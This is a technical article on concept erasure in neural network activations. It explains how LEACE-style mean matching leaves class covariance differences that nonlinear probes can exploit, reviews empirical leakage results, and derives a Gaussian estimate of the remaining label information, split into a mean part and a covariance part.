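# Gaussian estimates of the label information left after class means are equalised

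## Activations, labels and mean-matching erasure

Concept erasure edits a neural network's internal representations so that a chosen property of the input, such as a person's gender or the toxicity of a comment, becomes hard or impossible to predict from them. One family of methods moves the representations until every group (men and women, say, or toxic and harmless comments) has the same average. A linear classifier then does no better than a constant guess. The groups may still differ in how their values spread and vary together, and a more flexible classifier can use those differences to predict the property. The Gaussian estimate is a formula that uses only the groups' proportions and covariance matrices to estimate how much information about the property remains.

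### Activations, labels and probes

Each layer of a neural network computes a vector of numbers. The activation $X$ is the vector at one chosen layer, and its length $d$ is a few hundred in small models and several thousand in large language models. The label $Z$ is the concept value attached to the input, one of $K$ classes with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$. Most datasets record gender with $K=2$, while a set of part-of-speech tags might have $K=18$.

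A probe is a classifier trained to predict $Z$ from $X$ without changing the network. A linear probe computes one score per class, $b + Ax$, and converts the scores to probabilities. A nonlinear probe is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network with one or more hidden layers. The linear probes in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) are logistic regression, the difference between two class means, and linear discriminant analysis, which corrects that difference for the covariance of the activations. The paper's nonlinear probe is an MLP with three hidden layers.

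According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, high probe accuracy is evidence that the information is present. Low accuracy may mean that it is absent or only that the probe is too weak, and neither result shows whether the network uses the information. A very flexible probe can also fit noise, which is one reason many researchers have preferred linear probes. Another reason, given in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, is that a complex probe may infer features that the network never uses.

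When the aim of erasure is to stop anyone recovering gender from a stored vector, a complicated probe that succeeds matters as much as a simple one. The usual test is leakage, which is how far a newly trained probe beats the best constant guess after the edit. *MANCE* (2026) measures it as the test accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The probe has to be new because, as Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *TEMPER*, a classifier used to train an eraser can perform at chance while an attacker trained afterwards still predicts the attribute.

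### Why erase a concept

One motive for erasure is fairness. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of a company that wants to screen résumés without the candidate's gender affecting the outcome. *LEACE* (2023), which introduced the best-known mean-matching method, tested a similar case with a classifier that predicts a person's profession from the language model BERT's activations on a short biography. Erasing gender lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. It also reduced the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession, from 0.198 to 0.084, but the gap rose to 0.158 when the classifier was refitted on the erased activations.

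Privacy is another motive. Face-recognition systems store one vector per enrolled person, and Öztürk and colleagues point out that anyone who obtains these vectors can infer gender and ethnicity, although nobody trained the network to predict either. Hospitals have begun to share vectors instead of medical images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies chest X-ray vectors that are meant for diagnosing a collapsed lung but also reveal whether the patient has a chest tube.

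Researchers also use erasure to find out what a model relies on. In amnesic probing, they remove a concept, run the rest of the network and check how its performance changes. *LEACE* reports that erasing linearly readable part-of-speech information at every layer raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. This is good evidence that the model depends on the erased directions. But Barez and colleagues warn that such inferences are less reliable if the eraser leaves some of the concept behind or damages other concepts, which is why researchers want to measure what remains.

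### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of the label is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activation:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k .$$

Information is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. A balanced binary label has entropy $\log 2$, which is 0.693 nats or 1 bit. A label that splits 90 to 10 has entropy 0.325 nats.

For a continuous vector with density $f$, the corresponding quantity is the differential entropy $h(X) = -\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$. On its own it is an awkward number: it can be negative, and it changes if one rescales the activations. Differences between differential entropies behave better, because the effect of rescaling cancels. The mutual information between activation and label is such a difference:

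$$I(X;Z) = h(X) - \sum_k p_k\, h(X \mid Z=k) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid X).$$

The Gaussian estimate starts from the first expression, which compares the spread of all the activations with the average spread inside a class. In the second, $H(Z\mid X)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activation is known. This cannot be negative, so $I(X;Z)$ cannot exceed $H(Z)$. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, notes that it reaches this maximum only when the classes do not overlap. Ross also stresses that mutual information is sensitive to any kind of relationship, whether in the means, the variances or higher moments. It is zero only when the activation has the same distribution in every class, which is how *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* defines perfect erasure.

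A probe gives a lower bound on the label information $I(X;Z)$, but a probe that fails gives no upper bound. A probe's cross-entropy loss is the average negative log of the probability it assigns to the true class. No probe can get this loss below $H(Z\mid X)$, so $H(Z)$ minus the loss is at most $I(X;Z)$. Sampling error aside, a loss of 0.60 nats on a balanced binary label therefore implies at least 0.093 nats of label information.

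### Class means and class covariances

The class mean $\mu_k = \mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=k]$ is the average activation in class $k$, and the class covariance is

$$\Sigma_k = \mathbb{E}\big[(X-\mu_k)(X-\mu_k)^\top \mid Z=k\big],$$

a $d\times d$ matrix with the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. Write $\mu=\sum_k p_k\mu_k$ for the overall mean and $\Sigma$ for the total covariance, which ignores the labels.

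To relate $\Sigma$ to the $\Sigma_k$, split each activation's deviation from the overall mean into a deviation from its own class mean and the offset of that class mean: $X-\mu = (X-\mu_Z) + (\mu_Z-\mu)$. Multiply this out and take expectations. The cross terms vanish, since the deviations from a class mean average to zero within the class, and this leaves

$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_k p_k\Sigma_k}_{\Sigma_W} + \underbrace{\sum_k p_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top}_{\Sigma_B}.$$

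The total covariance $\Sigma$ is the sum of the pooled covariance $\Sigma_W$, which is the average covariance within the classes, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$. In one dimension, two equally common classes with means $-1$ and $1$ and variances 1 and 3 give $\Sigma_W=2$, $\Sigma_B=1$ and a total variance of 3. For a binary label with mean difference $\delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, $\Sigma_B=p_0p_1\delta\delta^\top$, which has variance along only one direction. With $K$ classes, there are at most $K-1$ such directions. When all the class means are equal, $\Sigma_B$ is zero and $\Sigma=\Sigma_W$.

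### The LEACE theorem

Encode the label as $K$ indicators, with $Z_k=1$ if the input belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. *LEACE* proves that three conditions are equivalent, provided every class has positive probability and the activations have finite means:

- Every class has the same mean, $\mu_k=\mu$.
- Every coordinate of $X$ has zero covariance with every indicator $Z_k$.
- No linear predictor $b+Ax$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction.

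The means and the covariances are related by $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z_k)=p_k(\mu_k-\mu)$, so the covariance is zero exactly when class $k$ has the overall mean.

When all classes have the same mean, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that a linear predictor's average loss within class $k$ is at least the loss it would incur by always outputting its average prediction for that class, $b+A\mu_k$. With equal means, this average is $b+A\mu$ for every class. The predictor's overall loss is therefore at least that of the constant prediction $b+A\mu$, which is at least that of the best constant.

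The converse follows from cross-entropy loss alone. The best constant predictor outputs the class probabilities $p_k$. At that predictor, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights for class $k$ is $p_k(\mu-\mu_k)$. If some class mean differs from $\mu$, the derivative for that class is not zero, so a small step in the weights gives a linear predictor with lower expected loss.

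The restriction to convex losses matters because classification error is not convex. Let class A take the value $-1$ three quarters of the time and $3$ otherwise, and let class B take $1$ three quarters of the time and $-3$ otherwise. Both means are zero, so logistic regression returns a constant, but the rule "positive means B" is right 75% of the time. He and colleagues make a related point about ranking scores. They also note that researchers estimate the means from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds exactly on that sample and only approximately on new data.

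### The LEACE map

A mean-matching eraser is any edit after which all classes have the same mean. Many edits qualify, even one that sends every activation to the same point, which is useless. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the mean-matching eraser that changes the activations least among affine edits, which multiply by a matrix and add a constant. When $\Sigma$ is invertible, it works as follows.

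1. Whiten. Subtract $\mu$ and multiply by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. The activations now have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
2. Project out the label directions. In the whitened coordinates the class means sit at $\Sigma^{-1/2}(\mu_k-\mu)$. Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection onto the space these vectors span, and subtract that component from each activation.
3. Unwhiten. Multiply by $\Sigma^{1/2}$ and add $\mu$ back.

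In one formula,

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu).$$

If $\Sigma$ is not invertible, a pseudoinverse takes the place of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. For a binary label the map simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta .$$

The fraction is a linear-discriminant score. It estimates, from the activation alone, which side of the overall mean the activation falls on. LEACE then moves the activation along $\delta$ by this score.

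Deleting the direction $\delta$ would equalise the class means, but whitening first lets LEACE do so with a smaller mean squared change. *LEACE* illustrates this with four equally likely points in the plane: $(1,2)$ and $(-1,0)$ in one class, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,-2)$ in the other. The class means are $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so deleting $\delta$ sets the second coordinate to zero, at a mean squared change of 2. Because the first coordinate is correlated with the second, LEACE instead replaces the second with a copy of the first, which reduces the change to 1. The paper proves that the LEACE map minimises the mean squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product.

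The map also removes at most $K-1$ dimensions. LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's activations when erasing 18 part-of-speech tags. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it found. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

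### The version that uses labels

LEACE needs labels for fitting but not afterwards, so it is a label-free eraser in use. If the label of every activation is available, a smaller edit will do: subtract each class's mean offset,

$$x' = x - (\mu_z-\mu).$$

For two equally common classes, this map moves each activation by half of $\delta$ towards the other class. An appendix to *LEACE* derives the map as the residual from regressing $X$ on $Z$, and shows that no other edit, affine or not, removes the covariance with the label with a smaller mean squared change. The map shifts every activation in a class by the same vector, so each $\Sigma_k$ is unchanged and the total covariance drops from $\Sigma$ to $\Sigma_W$.

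The label-using map makes a smaller edit, but it can add information about $Z$ to the data. A label-free map is a function of $X$ alone, and by the data processing inequality no function of $X$ can contain more information about $Z$ than $X$ does. The label-using map also depends on $Z$, so this limit doesn't apply to it. Suppose a coordinate takes only whole-number values, with a mean of 2.3 in one class and 2.6 in the other, and the two classes are equally common. Subtracting the offsets adds 0.15 to every value in the first class and takes 0.15 from every value in the second. The means now agree, but every value in the first class is 0.15 above a whole number and every value in the second is 0.15 below one, so the label can be recovered with certainty. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, reports a milder form of this effect from preliminary experiments, in which networks trained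 from scratch on data edited this way often predicted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. The group recommends the label-using map mainly for frozen models, which can't adapt to such traces.

### Why the theorem stops at linear predictors

The proof uses linearity only once, to replace a predictor's average output in a class with its output at the class mean. For a nonlinear predictor, these two values can differ. The average of $x^2$ over a class depends on the variance as well as the mean, so a predictor that squares its input can distinguish two classes with equal means and unequal variances. Neither LEACE map is designed to remove such covariance differences. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) accordingly describes linear erasers as protecting only against linear adversaries.

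Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the theorem to predictors that are polynomials of degree $N$. Defeating all of these requires the classes to agree in every moment up to order $N$. This means equal means for degree 1, and equal means and covariances for degree 2, which is the target of quadratic erasers. An unrestricted predictor fails only if the whole distribution is the same in every class. *LEACE* conjectures that no tractable edit can achieve this without damaging the activations, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. It notes that, in the worst case, the activations could hold the label in encrypted form.

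## What equal class means leave in place

### Class covariances under mean matching

LEACE applies one affine map, $r(x)=Ax+b$, to every activation. It sends the mean of class $k$ to $A\mu_k+b$, so an activation's deviation from its class mean becomes $A(x-\mu_k)$, and the class covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_k' = A\,\Sigma_k A^\top .$$

With two classes, numbered 1 and 2, the difference between the covariances changes in the same way, from $D=\Sigma_2-\Sigma_1$ to $ADA^\top$. LEACE is unlikely to make this zero, because it moves each activation only along the direction of the mean difference $\delta$. For any weight vector $w$ at right angles to $\delta$, erasure doesn't change the score $w^\top x$, so it doesn't change the score's variance within either class. The covariances therefore agree after LEACE only if every such score already had equal variances in the two classes. For activations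 of length 768, the symmetric matrix $D$ has 295,296 independent entries, and the class covariances can still differ in 294,528 degrees of freedom after LEACE.

More than the covariance survives. The scores at right angles to $\delta$ keep their whole joint distribution, and together they determine the erased activation. The label information after LEACE is therefore exactly the information that those $d-1$ scores contained before. The same is true for any other affine eraser that collapses only the direction $\delta$. SPLINCE, a variant that also preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label, collapses the same direction as LEACE when the concept is binary, as He and colleagues note. Choosing between them can greatly affect a model that was trained on the original activations, but it can't change what an ideal nonlinear attacker recovers.

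With more than two classes, LEACE preserves every score at right angles to all the differences between class means.

The label-using map leaves every class covariance unchanged. A similar result holds for steering, which aims to change a model's behaviour by moving the activations of one class (toxic text, say) towards those of another. In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove that the smallest affine change that makes the two class means equal is a plain shift, which they note leaves the covariance unchanged.

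### Where the differences come from

The simplest source of remaining label information is a feature that varies more in one class. Harmless comments can be about anything, whereas the toxic comments in a dataset may concentrate on a few subjects. A coordinate that depends on the subject then has a larger variance among the harmless comments, even if its average is the same in both classes.

A feature that is either present or absent has mean $q$ and variance $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the frequency with which it is present, so classes that differ in this frequency usually differ in both mean and variance. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when a comment contains a swear word and 0 otherwise, and another coordinate does the same for words in capitals. Each is 1 in half of the toxic comments and a tenth of the harmless ones, and the two are independent within each class. The class means differ by 0.4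 in both coordinates, so $\delta$ points along their sum. LEACE replaces the sum with its average and does not change the difference between the two coordinates.

That difference averages zero in both classes, but its variance is 0.5 among toxic comments and 0.18 among harmless ones. If the classes are equally common, a probe that labels a comment toxic whenever exactly one of the two features is present is right 66% of the time, compared with 78% for the best possible classifier before erasure. Much of the accuracy therefore remains, even though erasure replaces two features that a linear probe could use with one that a fitted linear probe can't.

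The label can also affect how two features vary together. Swear words might tend to appear with capitals in one class but not in the other, even though each is equally frequent in both. The covariance between the two features then depends on the label, while their means and variances are the same in both classes.

### Two Gaussian classes on a line

The running example has two equally likely classes on a line, both Gaussian with mean 0. Class 1 has variance 1 and class 2 has variance 4. This example can arise from data with two uncorrelated coordinates, where the class means differ in the first coordinate and the second is distributed as above. LEACE sets the first coordinate to a constant and leaves the second unchanged.

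A logistic probe fitted to this data returns a constant, because the means are equal, and its accuracy is 50%. To find the best classifier, compare the two densities at a point $x$:

$$\log\frac{f_2(x)}{f_1(x)} = -\log 2 + \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{x^2}{8} = \frac{3x^2}{8} - \log 2 .$$

This is positive when $x^2 > \tfrac{8}{3}\log 2 \approx 1.85$, so the best rule is to choose class 2 when $|x|$ exceeds 1.36. This rule correctly classifies 83% of class 1 and 50% of class 2, or about 66% overall. The Gaussian estimate for these classes is 0.11 nats, out of a possible 0.69.

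The 50% figure is for a probe trained with a convex loss, as *LEACE* requires. A single threshold tuned for accuracy, "class 2 if $x$ exceeds 1.36", is right about 58% of the time because large positive values come mostly from class 2. Large negative values do too, but a single threshold has to misclassify those.

An MLP has no such trouble. Two hidden units with the usual rectified-linear activation can compute $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$, whose sum is $|x|$.

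Unequal spread also affects which activations are near each other. In the running example, the average squared distance between two draws is 2 if both come from class 1, 5 if they come from different classes, and 8 if both come from class 2. Members of class 1 are therefore closer on average to one another than to members of class 2, even though the class means are equal. Singh and colleagues prove that equalising the covariances as well as the means removes this kind of clustering in expectation.

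### Quadratic classifiers in many dimensions

The same comparison of densities works for Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions. If both have mean $\mu$, then

$$\log\frac{f_2(x)}{f_1(x)} = \tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_1}{\det\Sigma_2} + \tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top\big(\Sigma_1^{-1}-\Sigma_2^{-1}\big)(x-\mu).$$

The part that depends on $x$ is quadratic and vanishes when the two covariances are equal. If the covariances are equal but the means differ, the quadratic terms cancel and leave the linear score of linear discriminant analysis.

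A quadratic probe is a linear probe that also receives all the products $x_ix_j$ as inputs, so the LEACE theorem applies to the longer list of inputs. The probe beats the best constant predictor, in cross-entropy, exactly when the classes differ in the mean of at least one of these inputs. Once the means of the original coordinates agree, the class mean of $x_ix_j$ is the $(i,j)$ entry of $\Sigma_k$ plus a constant shared by all classes. So with enough data, a quadratic probe on mean-matched activations beats the best constant if and only if the class covariances differ, whether or not the classes are Gaussian. This is the degree-2 case of the extension by Quirke and Belrose.

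The 66% accuracy comes from a single coordinate. With two independent coordinates, as in the running example, the best accuracy is 74%, and with ten it is 93%. Much smaller differences can also reveal the class if enough coordinates have them. For example, if 768 independent Gaussian coordinates each have a variance 20% larger in class 2, no single coordinate is of much use, but the sum of their squares separates the classes with about 96% accuracy. This figure is idealised, because real activations are correlated and an attacker has to learn from limited data which directions differ, but it shows why small covariance differences can't be dismissed in a wide layer.

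### The XOR pattern

Sometimes every coordinate has the same variance in both classes and only the correlation differs. Suppose the input is a pair of sentences and the label records whether they express the same sentiment. One coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ for the sentiment of the first sentence, and another does the same for the second. The "same" class consists of the points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the "different" class of $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, all equally likely. This is the XOR pattern, named after the logical operation "exclusive or". The class covariances are

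$$\Sigma_{\text{same}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Sigma_{\text{different}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neither coordinate alone helps predict the label, but the product $x_1x_2$ determines it. LEACE would leave these activations unchanged because the class means are already equal.

A softer version has two Gaussian classes in which each coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $0.6$ in one class and $-0.6$ in the other. The best rule classifies by whether the coordinates have the same sign, and it is right about 70% of the time. A researcher who compared the classes one neuron at a time would find identical distributions. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees reveals the difference, because $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ has variance 1.6 in the first class and 0.4 in the second, the same four-to-one ratio as in the running example. In general, a covariance difference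 always appears as a difference in variance along the eigenvectors of $D$ with nonzero eigenvalues, which need not line up with individual neurons.

### Attacks on erased face embeddings

This shows only what could remain after mean matching. He and colleagues measured what attackers recover in practice, using CelebA, about 200,000 face photographs, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes such as smiling or high cheekbones. They formed 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the sensitive concept to erase. The activations were 768-dimensional outputs of four image models (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE). For each pair they fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained the attackers on a second group and tested them on a third.

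The attackers' performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that an attacker gives a randomly chosen image with the attribute a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The results below are averages over the 85 pairs, and the ranges cover the four image models.

| Probe for the erased attribute | AUROC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | exactly 0.5 |
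| Linear, new people | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| MLP, new people | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The linear attackers do slightly better than chance on new people because the means match exactly only on the fitting sample. He and colleagues show that, when the concept is strongly represented, the remaining squared mean difference grows with $d/n$, where $n$ is the size of the fitting sample. This difference is too small to explain the MLP's score. Erasure also weakened strong attackers only slightly. Among images with the same value of the task attribute, they kept between 91.5% and 97.3% of their original advantage over chance. On chest X-rays, where the concept was the presence of a chest tube, the better attacker's AUROC fell further, from 0.934 to 0.804.

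The CelebA result is strong evidence of nonlinear leakage, but it doesn't show how much of the leakage is due to covariance. An MLP can use any difference between two distributions, including skewness or separate clusters that average to the same mean. In the running example, ranking points by $|x|$ gives an AUROC of 0.70. A single Gaussian direction with equal means would need a variance ratio of roughly 21 to reach 0.863 and 42 to reach 0.903. Ratios that large would be surprising in one direction, but the same scores could come from many directions with modest ratios, or from classes with identical covariances and different higher moments. He and colleagues trained only logistic regression and MLPs, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

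With an evaluation that relies on linear probes, it would be hard to tell whether an eraser had removed a concept or moved it out of the means and into the covariances. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) compares erasers by how well they preserve a task, counting only those whose leakage to a linear probe is below 10%. It gives stronger probes in an appendix. An eraser that moved the concept into the covariances would pass the main criterion, and might even look better than other erasers because it would have destroyed less information.

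### Measurements that isolate covariance

Better evidence comes from comparing an edit that equalises only the means with one that also equalises the covariances. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (Cai, Kim and Joo, 2026) makes this comparison for a slightly different problem, in which a service wants to delete certain classes, such as the identity of a person who has objected to recognition, from the image features it releases. The paper tests whether someone can train a new classifier that still recognises the deleted classes. Its 21 settings cover seven combinations of dataset and network, each with three numbers of deleted classes.

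The experiments used both LEACE and QLEACE, Quirke and Belrose's quadratic eraser, which equalises class covariances as well as class means. The table gives the share of test inputs from deleted classes that a new classifier labelled correctly.

| Features | Linear probe | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| After LEACE | 22.8% | 71.0% |
| After QLEACE | 0.1% | 9.3% |

LEACE lowered the MLP's accuracy by only 12 points, and QLEACE lowered it by another 62, which suggests that the MLP relied heavily on covariance differences. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covariance. The linear probe's accuracy also fell, from 22.8% to 0.1%, although both erasers are meant to equalise the means and a linear probe shouldn't benefit from unequal covariances. The two methods probably also differ in how well they match the means on new data. QLEACE also uses a separate map for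 each class, so it can change the activations in many more ways than LEACE.

Even after QLEACE, an MLP could distinguish the deleted classes from the remaining ones much better than chance. Trained only for this task, it reached an AUROC of 0.947 after LEACE and 0.832 after QLEACE. Recognising that an input belongs to some deleted class is easier than naming the class.

A second experiment by Cai and colleagues comes closer to isolating covariance. Their method, ERASE-M, moves each input from a deleted class onto one of the remaining classes, matching both the mean and the shape of the destination class. They also ran an otherwise identical version that matches only the mean. Linear detectors performed almost the same on both, with AUROCs of 0.546 for the mean-only version and 0.541 for the full one. An MLP with two hidden layers reached 0.738 on the mean-only version and 0.541 on the full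 one. When the MLP had to distinguish the moved inputs from genuine members of the destination class, its AUROCs were 0.762 and 0.541.

We would expect this pattern if an MLP mainly used unequal covariances after mean matching. However, the experiment may overstate their share because, for classes with enough training samples, the full version matches a mixture of several Gaussians instead of a single covariance matrix, which also matches some higher moments. Detectors did better when Cai and colleagues replaced these mixtures with one Gaussian per class, so part of the improvement comes from structure beyond the covariance.

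The nearest comparison for language models is in *MANCE*. Average leakage over 39 settings was 18.6 points after LEACE and fell to 8.9 after a further edit deleted two directions along which the classes had unequal variance. Deleting a direction removes every class difference along it, not only the difference in variance, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of covariance either.

A more direct test would be to train a quadratic probe and an MLP on the same LEACE-erased activations. Apart from the small errors in the means, anything the quadratic probe recovered would have to come from covariance differences, and a large advantage for the MLP would point to higher moments. But 768 coordinates give 295,296 distinct products, far more than the 7,200 training examples per setting in *MANCE*, so the quadratic probe could easily fit noise. Reducing the activations to a few dozen directions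 first would make the probe trainable, but might discard the directions in which the classes differ.

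## The Gaussian estimate and its two parts

### From entropies to determinants

There is also a way to estimate the remaining label information without training a probe. It starts from the label information written as a difference of entropies, $h(X)-\sum_k p_k\,h(X\mid Z=k)$, an identity that Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers*, prove for a continuous input and a discrete label. The difficulty is that each entropy depends on a whole density, and a few thousand activations are far too few to estimate a density in 768 dimensions. Gaussians are a convenient exception, because their entropy depends only on the covariance. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), which builds several information measures from such entropies, gives it as

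$$h = \tfrac12\log\big((2\pi e)^d\det\Sigma\big).$$

The determinant is the product of the variances along the distribution's principal axes, so its square root is proportional to the volume over which the distribution spreads. The mean doesn't appear because moving a distribution doesn't change its spread.

Now treat each class, and also the mixture of all the classes, as if it were Gaussian with the covariance it really has. The constant $\tfrac d2\log(2\pi e)$ appears once in $h(X)$ and, because the class probabilities sum to one, once in the average over classes. It cancels, which leaves the Gaussian estimate:

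$$I_G = \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma - \tfrac12\sum_k p_k\log\det\Sigma_k .$$

This requires computing $K+1$ determinants, which takes seconds even when $d$ is several thousand. In the running example, with two equally likely classes of mean 0 and variances 1 and 4, the total variance is 2.5. The estimate is $\tfrac12\log 2.5-\tfrac14\log 1-\tfrac14\log 4=0.112$ nats, a little above the true value of 0.093.

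The two figures differ because a mixture of different Gaussians is not Gaussian. So even if every class is exactly Gaussian, the formula is an approximation whenever there is any label information to measure. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, so errors in the first term raise the estimate and errors in the class terms lower it.

### Its use in feature extraction

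The formula is older than concept erasure. Engineers first wanted it for the opposite purpose, to compress a long list of measurements into a short one that keeps as much label information as possible. In *Maximizing information content in feature extraction*, Padmanabhan and Dharanipragada (2005) set out to quantify how much a set of acoustic features helps distinguish phonetic classes in speech recognition.

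Zoran Nenadic's *Information Discriminant Analysis* (2007), or IDA, made the Gaussian estimate itself the objective. IDA looks for a matrix $T$ with only a few rows for which the estimate computed on $TX$ is as large as possible. The objective has an explicit gradient,

$$\nabla_T I_G = (T\Sigma T^\top)^{-1}T\Sigma - \sum_k p_k\,(T\Sigma_kT^\top)^{-1}T\Sigma_k ,$$

but the best $T$ generally has no closed form. The code that Nenadic published at UC Irvine therefore starts from a matrix chosen by the user and improves it step by step. The accompanying tutorial recommends the conjugate-gradient method when $T$ has many entries, since it is generally faster than the default optimiser.

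Linear discriminant analysis, then the established alternative, can produce at most $K-1$ features, so a binary label allows only one, however much the class covariances differ. IDA has no such limit. But Chen, Carson and colleagues (2012), in *Communications Inspired Linear Discriminant Analysis*, object that IDA discards higher-order information when it replaces the entropy of the mixture with that of one Gaussian. They instead maximise the true mutual information between the label and a noisy projection of the data, modelling each class as a mixture of Gaussians and estimating the gradient by simulation at every step.

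The objection matters more for erasure than it did for feature extraction, where overlooking some label information makes the features slightly worse. Someone who overlooks it when checking an eraser may release vectors that still reveal gender.

### The mean part and the covariance part

Adding and subtracting $\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_W$ splits the estimate in two:

$$I_G = \underbrace{\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma}{\det\Sigma_W}}_{\text{mean part}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\Big[\log\det\Sigma_W-\sum_k p_k\log\det\Sigma_k\Big]}_{\text{covariance part}} .$$

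The split is exact. Since $\Sigma=\Sigma_W+\Sigma_B$, the mean part is also

$$\tfrac12\log\det\big(I+\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B\big).$$

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_B$ measure the variance between class means relative to the variance within classes. None is negative, and all are zero only when the class means are equal. Linear discriminant analysis ranks its directions by these eigenvalues, so its $K-1$ features keep the whole estimate when all classes have the same covariance.

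For two classes $\Sigma_B$ is $p_1p_2\delta\delta^\top$, and the matrix determinant lemma reduces the mean part to

$$\tfrac12\log\big(1+p_1p_2\,\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta\big).$$

The quantity $\delta^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\delta$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which is larger for the same gap when the activations vary little in the gap's direction. *Understanding Submodular Information Measure Based Objectives for Representation Learning* (2026) derives the same separation for a training objective built from log-determinants. The means again enter only through this logarithm, and the other terms depend only on the covariances within the classes.

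In the earlier example of toxic comments, both parts of the estimate are nonzero. Each of the two features, a swear word and a word in capitals, has variance 0.25 among toxic comments and 0.09 among harmless ones. If the classes are equally common, the pooled variance is 0.17. The means differ by 0.4 in both features, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is $2\times0.16/0.17=1.88$. The mean part is then 0.193 nats and the covariance part is 0.125 nats. These numbers are rough because present-or-absent features are far from Gaussian, but they suggest that a sizeable share of the information lies outside the means even when a linear probe works well.

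### Estimates that assume a shared covariance

Many Gaussian calculations of mutual information include only the mean part. The textbook formula, as *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* states it for two jointly Gaussian vectors $X$ and $Y$, is

$$I(X;Y)=\tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_{XX}}{\det\Sigma_{X|Y}},\qquad \Sigma_{X|Y}=\Sigma_{XX}-\Sigma_{XY}\Sigma_{YY}^{-1}\Sigma_{YX}.$$

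If $Y$ consists of the class indicators, with one left out so that $\Sigma_{YY}$ is invertible, the formula gives exactly the mean part of the estimate. The matrix $\Sigma_{X|Y}$ is the covariance that remains after a linear regression of $X$ on $Y$. This regression predicts the class mean for every activation, so the remaining covariance is the pooled covariance $\Sigma_W$.

The formula has no covariance part because jointly Gaussian vectors have the same conditional covariance for every value of $Y$. After mean matching, it gives zero for any data, including the running example and the XOR pattern, in which an attacker can read the label perfectly. This result adds nothing to the LEACE theorem, which already guarantees that a linear probe will fail.

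Mean matching makes $\Sigma_B$ zero and $\Sigma$ equal to $\Sigma_W$, so the mean part of the Gaussian estimate is zero and only the covariance part remains. On new data, the means match only approximately, so the mean part is usually slightly positive.

### Why the covariance part is never negative

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D(f\,\|\,g)$ is the average of $\log\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}$ over draws from $f$. It measures how different two distributions are, and it is zero only if they are the same. Chen and Kortje (2024), in *Divergence Maximizing Linear Projection for Supervised Dimension Reduction*, use the standard formula for two Gaussians with equal means. Applied to one class covariance and the pooled covariance, it is

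$$D\big(\mathcal N(m,\Sigma_k)\,\|\,\mathcal N(m,\Sigma_W)\big)=\tfrac12\Big[\log\frac{\det\Sigma_W}{\det\Sigma_k}-d+\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_k\big)\Big].$$

Average this over the classes with weights $p_k$. The class covariances average to $\Sigma_W$, so the trace terms average to $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W^{-1}\Sigma_W)=d$ and cancel the $-d$. What is left is the covariance part:

$$\sum_k p_k\,D\big(\mathcal N(m,\Sigma_k)\,\|\,\mathcal N(m,\Sigma_W)\big)=\tfrac12\Big[\log\det\Sigma_W-\sum_k p_k\log\det\Sigma_k\Big].$$

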